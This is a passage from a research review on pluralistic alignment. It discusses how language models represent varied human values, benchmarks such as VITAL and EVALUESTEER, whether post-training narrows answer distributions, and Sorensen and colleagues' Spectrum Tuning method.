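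Asking people directly also reduces two risks of inferring their values from ratings. Several sets of values can explain the same ratings, so an inferred profile may be wrong, and a correct one may expose something the person wanted to keep private. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026) used a 57-item questionnaire to score 959 Americans on 19 values.

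### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues turned the World Values Survey answers of 93,000 people into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then tested whether a model could read 200 of one person's statements and predict that person's answers to other questions.

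With answers grouped into broad options, such as agreeing or disagreeing, ten models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 55% and 65%, while random guessing scored 45%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 64.7% when given 200 facts about the individual. Always choosing the world's most common answer, without using any facts about the individual, did about as well, at 64.95%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had no table of other people's answers.

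The study is weaker evidence against using demographics than Jiang and colleagues suggest. In their table, demographics alone helped almost as much as 50 value statements, although they stress that adding demographics to value statements gave GPT-4o no significant benefit.

| Information given to GPT-4o | Accuracy on broad options |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Demographics only | 60.3% |
| 50 value statements | 60.6% |
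| 200 value statements | 63.5% |

With more detailed answer options, GPT-4o did better when given only demographics (40.7%) than when given 200 value statements (35.6%). Demographics seem most useful when little else is known about a person, or when a model uses the other information poorly.

Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the broad options from 54.3% to 74.7%, slightly above a method that looked up the most similar respondents and copied their majority answer (73.7%). Its accuracy also became more even across continents, with the largest gain in South America, where it had been worst. Because the training data included other people's answers to the same questions, these figures show that the model can predict a new person's answers to questions it was trained on, but not that it can predict views on a new subject.

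### Consulting models of communities

Another approach leaves the main model unchanged and supplements it with other models. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small "community models" on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each one comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments differently for each kind of pluralism.

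For Overton pluralism, the main model summarises all the comments in one response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and uses it to answer. For distributional pluralism, it produces answer probabilities after reading each comment, and a program averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population. For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 with the comment from a community that makes up 60% of the population, and 0.3 with the comment from one that makes up 40%, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

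Feng and colleagues tested this on models from 2023 and 2024, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. On average, responses covered 68.5% more of the values listed in ValuePrism. When asked to answer survey questions as a member of a given group would, ChatGPT matched the group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, up from 53.1%. Answer distributions also moved closer to national surveys, by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria, probably because the community models had learned mainly from American sources. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought answers closer to surveys from Nigeria and Kenya. Developers can therefore fill a gap without retraining the main model if they can find enough text by or about the community.

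The gains in coverage did not carry over to health. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 13,100 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as vaccination and organ donation, drawn from existing datasets including ValuePrism. Instructing a chatbot to reflect diverse views covered more values than Modular Pluralism on all eight post-trained models. Modular Pluralism also lagged on steering, but was more competitive on matching distributions. The community models' comments left out many of the relevant health perspectives, so summaries of those comments lacked them too.

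Later methods did better. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) introduced Ethos, which prompts one model to play several roles. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 31 values. For each question, it selects six and writes a comment from each by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with that value. The table gives the percentage of values covered on VITAL.

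| Main model | Plain question | Request for diverse views | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
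| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA beats Modular Pluralism on every model. But Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with simply asking a model for diverse views, and on five of the seven models VISPA beats that approach by only about two to three points. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and current chatbots follow such requests far better, so the advantage of an elaborate system may now be even smaller.

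### Steering reward models

Individual values also matter during training. In RLHF, a reward model scores the chatbot's answers. If it cannot take account of a user's values, it will push the chatbot towards the same answer for everyone. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Sorensen co-authored, tested whether a written profile of a user could steer these scores. It combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and verbose or concise, to create 288 artificial users. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then had to choose which of two responses a user would prefer.

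With a full profile of around 200 value statements and four style preferences, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 42% when it had no information about the user. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the researchers supplied only the relevant facts, partly because they had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The full profile contained the same facts, so the models evidently had trouble finding or applying them among the rest.

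Without a profile, the models tended to favour secular responses over religious ones. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no instruction about which mattered more, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. This bias towards style remained when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each type. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could adapt its tone to each user while the values in its answers stayed much the same, which is close to the value-washing that Kasirzadeh warned about.

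The artificial users let researchers separate values from style, but real people are less consistent. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and the best model scored 75.94%. The two benchmarks use different data, so their similar scores do not show that progress has stopped. A reward model's score on *Personalized RewardBench* also predicted fairly well how useful the model would be for choosing a chatbot's responses or training the chatbot, which gives developers a practical reason to improve that score.

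## Does alignment training narrow the range of answers?

Training can reduce variety when a reward model favours the same answers for every user. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesised that the problem is more general, and that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism, which is how closely the frequencies of a model's answers match those in a population.

The argument begins with pretraining. A model that learns to predict text does best when its probabilities match how often people write each thing. Suppose 60% of the people who discuss the friend's terrible novel online recommend the kind lie and 40% recommend honesty. A model that gives the lie a probability of p then has an average loss of

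−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

and this is lowest when p is 0.6. Post-training lacks this property. In the simplified version of RLHF, the model scored best by recommending the lie every time.

The usual penalty for straying from the starting model does not remove this effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β is higher when the penalty is weaker. If the model starts by recommending the lie 60% of the time, and the lie scores 0.6 and the other answer 0.4, it ends up recommending the lie 65% of the time when β is 1, 92% when β is 10 and 99.8% when β is 30.

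So post-training can move a model away from the population it learned from, though the argument doesn't establish how often this happens. Pretraining also matches a model to people who write online, who may differ from a country's adults, so Sorensen and colleagues limit their hypothesis to internet users. They add that overfitting, or hints in a question's wording, may disrupt the match.

### The 2024 test

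To test the hypothesis, Sorensen and colleagues compared models with survey respondents using Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. It compares each set, P and Q, with their average, M:

distance = √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

Suppose a population splits 60/40 and a model always gives the majority answer. The average of 60/40 and 100/0 is 80/20. With base-2 logarithms, the two sums come to 0.15 and 0.32, and the square root of their average is about 0.49. Identical sets score 0, and sets with nothing in common score 1. (Sorensen and colleagues do not state their base. Natural logarithms would give 0.40 here, but the choice does not affect comparisons between their models.)

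They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which collects cross-national surveys, along with a personality inventory of 120 statements. For each question they recorded the probability a model gave to each answer letter, averaged over five prompts. The table shows the distance before and after post-training.

| Model | Post-training | Japan | United States | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Alpaca) | Example answers | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
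| LLaMA (Tulu) | Example answers | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA2 7B | RLHF | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B | RLHF | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | Example answers, RLHF | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | Unknown | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

For comparison, Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart. The results agreed with earlier work. Santurkar and colleagues had found that post-trained versions of GPT-3 and another model, Jurassic, gave answers less similar to the American public's than the pretrained versions did. Durmus and colleagues had tested only post-trained models, and found that the models concentrated on a few answers where people were divided.

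The exception, GPT-3 on the personality test, is hard to interpret because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two they compared were versions of the same model.

The roadmap's main table labels Alpaca and Tulu as RLHF models, but its appendix lists only instruction fine-tuning for them, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Distances rose for these models too, so rewarding preferred answers cannot be the whole explanation. Imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but if each question comes with one example answer, a model minimizes that loss by always giving that answer.

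The distance measure also favors uncertain models, so part of what the test measured as pluralism was uncertainty. A model that picks between two answers at random is only 0.09 from a population split 60/40, even though its choices aren't based on any information about that population. Sorensen and colleagues checked for this by shuffling each model's probabilities among the answers, which preserves their spread but scrambles the opinions. Distances rose in almost every case, so the original probabilities did partly reflect people's opinions. But pretrained Gemma with shuffled probabilities was 0.45 from Japanese respondents, still closer than post-trained Gemma with its probabilities unshuffled. The same was true of both LLaMA2 models. On the survey questions, every pretrained model also spread its probabilities more evenly than the real respondents' answers were spread.

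### Several answers or one fuller answer

A model might give less varied answers because each answer contains more. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake and colleagues drew five responses per question from Llama 2 7B before and after post-training. On 434 yes-or-no questions about disputed topics, the average overlap in vocabulary between responses rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the pretrained model mostly answered yes or no, while the post-trained model mostly gave both sides. When a pretrained response contained something the post-trained one left out, GPT-4 usually rated the pretrained response as unhelpful.

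This is good evidence that variety can fall while Overton pluralism rises, though it comes from one small model whose responses had become about eleven times as long. Two is also not always the right number of sides to give. One question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both sides of that may be false balance. On more complicated questions, the chatbots in Poole-Dayan's study covered well under half of the viewpoints.

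Post-trained models may also encode more about public opinion than their answers show. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had models express a group's opinions in three ways: through the probabilities of the answer letters, by writing a string of 30 sample answers, and by stating percentages. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the group's, so a model that gives 100/0 when the group is split 60/40 has an error of 0.4. GPT-4's average error was 0.550 with letter probabilities, 0.278 with sample answers and 0.229 with stated percentages, compared with 0.363 for giving every option an equal share. Even when the prompt stated the bias of a coin, letter probabilities did not match it.

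The roadmap's test used letter probabilities, the method that made GPT-4 look worst. But distributional pluralism concerns the answers a model gives, and letter probabilities determine those answers. A model's knowledge of the percentages helps only if a developer uses it, for example by asking the model for percentages and drawing answers with a random number generator.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on three pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, using 59 American survey questions about the economy. In one task the models answered as individual respondents, and in the other they estimated the percentages. The table shows average error on the measure Meister and colleagues used.

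| Model | Answering: pretrained | Answering: post-trained | Estimating: pretrained | Estimating: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving every answer an equal share scored 0.271, so much of the pretrained models' lead in answering again comes from how widely they spread their answers. The pretrained models captured some real differences between groups such as Democrats and Protestants, but shrank them to about 70% of their true size. Post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, which suggests stereotyping. Claude Opus 4.6, the only frontier model in the study, was the best estimator, with an error of 0.142. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much post-training narrowed its answers, because the company does not release the pretrained version.

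### Larger and more controlled tests

The roadmap called for experiments in more domains. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each choice the participants made. In three model families, post-trained versions almost always did worse than pretrained ones. On average, the fit worsened only slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations with instruction training and 0.14 with reasoning training. However, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

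Narrowing alone does not explain this, because the models also became less accurate at predicting the most common human choice. If post-training had only concentrated their answers on that choice, their accuracy would have stayed the same or improved. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on human choices, predicted behaviour better than its starting model, even on new tasks.

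Dierking and colleagues tested for a direct causal link by controlling the training. They took everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, and trained models to prefer one side. Models trained by imitation soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to, which reduced their steerable pluralism. Both effects also appeared under RLHF and under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

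Most steering failures occurred where the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognise such answers restored much of its steerability and left its default preference mostly intact. Dierking and colleagues designed the one-sided training to isolate a cause and do not present it as a description of commercial chatbots, which learn from many objectives at once.

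The stage at which models lose variety depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through 15 tasks. Reasoning models lost more variety during imitation training, and ordinary instruction models lost more during DPO. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found that the effect of each stage varied with the training recipe and model size. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem just by avoiding RLHF.

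The narrowing affects survey research. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but their answers varied too little, even after training on an earlier round of the survey. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports a similar failure for shopping decisions, where models reproduced general preferences but not the spread in how much people would buy.

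### Sameness between models

Mode collapse means that a model keeps producing one or a few kinds of answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Artificial Hivemind*, which shares three authors with the roadmap. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

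Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper baseline. Responses to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. In their new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, though time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

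Neither team collected human responses to the same requests, so it is unknown how much more varied people's answers would be. Comparing finished models also cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of shared pretraining data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that users can still get some variety by asking for it.

### Spectrum Tuning

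Sorensen's own remedy is to change the training. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) first compiled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Some tasks contain one person's survey answers or ratings, and others contain poems of one type or random draws from a known distribution. Every task consists of a description followed by a series of outputs, each with an input if it needs one. In a survey task, each input is a question and each output is the person's answer.

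During training, a program picks a task, shuffles its examples and joins them into a single text. The model reads the whole text but learns only from predicting the outputs. In a fifth of cases the program removes the task description, and the first output is then not used for training because the model has nothing to base a prediction on. Training makes one pass through the data, because repeated passes could teach the model particular answers instead of how often each one occurs.

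If the description mentions only draws from an urn of red and blue balls, the model should give both colours a substantial probability on the first draw. After three reds and a blue, a model that started by treating every mix as equally likely should put the chance of red at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. Training on the first draw teaches the model to cover the possible outputs, and training on later draws teaches it to adjust to evidence. The same skills apply to predicting the answers of a person whose earlier answers appear in the prompt.

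Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the resulting models with the pretrained ones and with the companies' post-trained versions. The companies' post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on Spectrum Suite and increased it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy more often than it lowered it.

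Much of the harm came from overconfidence. Pretrained Gemma correctly predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey 42.1% of the time and Google's post-trained version 40.4%, but loss, which is higher when a model gives the actual answer less probability, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. With Spectrum Tuning, accuracy was 42.6% and loss 1.36. Spectrum Tuning had lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on data sources kept out of training. Its accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and about the same in the other ten.

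To measure variety, the researchers used 22 tasks whose answers a program could check, and counted the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts. They also tested how closely the models matched answer frequencies in seven datasets kept out of training, most of which record human responses. The table shows averages over the three models. Its last row gives Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance used in the roadmap.

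| | Pretrained | Companies' post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Divergence from target frequencies | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Without examples, the pretrained models mostly produced invalid answers and the companies' versions repeated themselves. Three examples brought the pretrained models close to Spectrum Tuning, so its main advantage is that it works from a description alone. At matching frequencies, Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one, which is a modest improvement. Its improvement over the companies' post-trained versions was large.

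In one variation relevant to the roadmap's hypothesis, the researchers started from the companies' post-trained models, and Spectrum Tuning still brought average divergence down to 0.069. Together with the recognition training by Dierking and colleagues, this result suggests that much of the loss is reversible.

Spectrum Tuning does not yet produce a good general chatbot. On standard tests of ability, the tuned models performed about as well as pretrained ones and generally worse than the companies' versions. In a human evaluation of Gemma, the tuned models gave significantly more distinct usable responses on one set of open-ended prompts but did no better than the pretrained model on another, where they often ignored instructions such as "in five words". The method also takes the internal representations of a few formatting markers from the companies' post-trained models, and variety fell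 sharply when the researchers replaced these with random values. Spectrum Tuning requires access to a model's weights, which most leading companies do not provide. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether a single model can be both the best chatbot and a faithful source of varied answers.

### An outside competition

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition provided a partial external check on Spectrum Tuning. Teams had to predict both how individual raters would label short texts and how the labels would divide overall. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another. Sorensen and Choi (2025) won both tasks with the system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They applied Spectrum Tuning to Gemma 3 12B, trained the resulting model further on each competition dataset, and included a rater's earlier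 labels in the prompt.

Spectrum Tuning contributed only a little to the win. Leaving it out raised the error in predicting individual labels for irony from 28.9% to 30.3% and significantly worsened the predicted split. Leaving it out made no significant difference on the other three datasets. Two of those had only 50 test items each, too few to reveal a small benefit, but the sarcasm dataset had 704, and its scores were almost identical with and without Spectrum Tuning.

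The rater's earlier labels mattered far more. When Sorensen and Choi cut them to a single example, results were significantly worse in seven of eight comparisons. The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also predicted each rater's labels by including that rater's earlier labels in the prompt.
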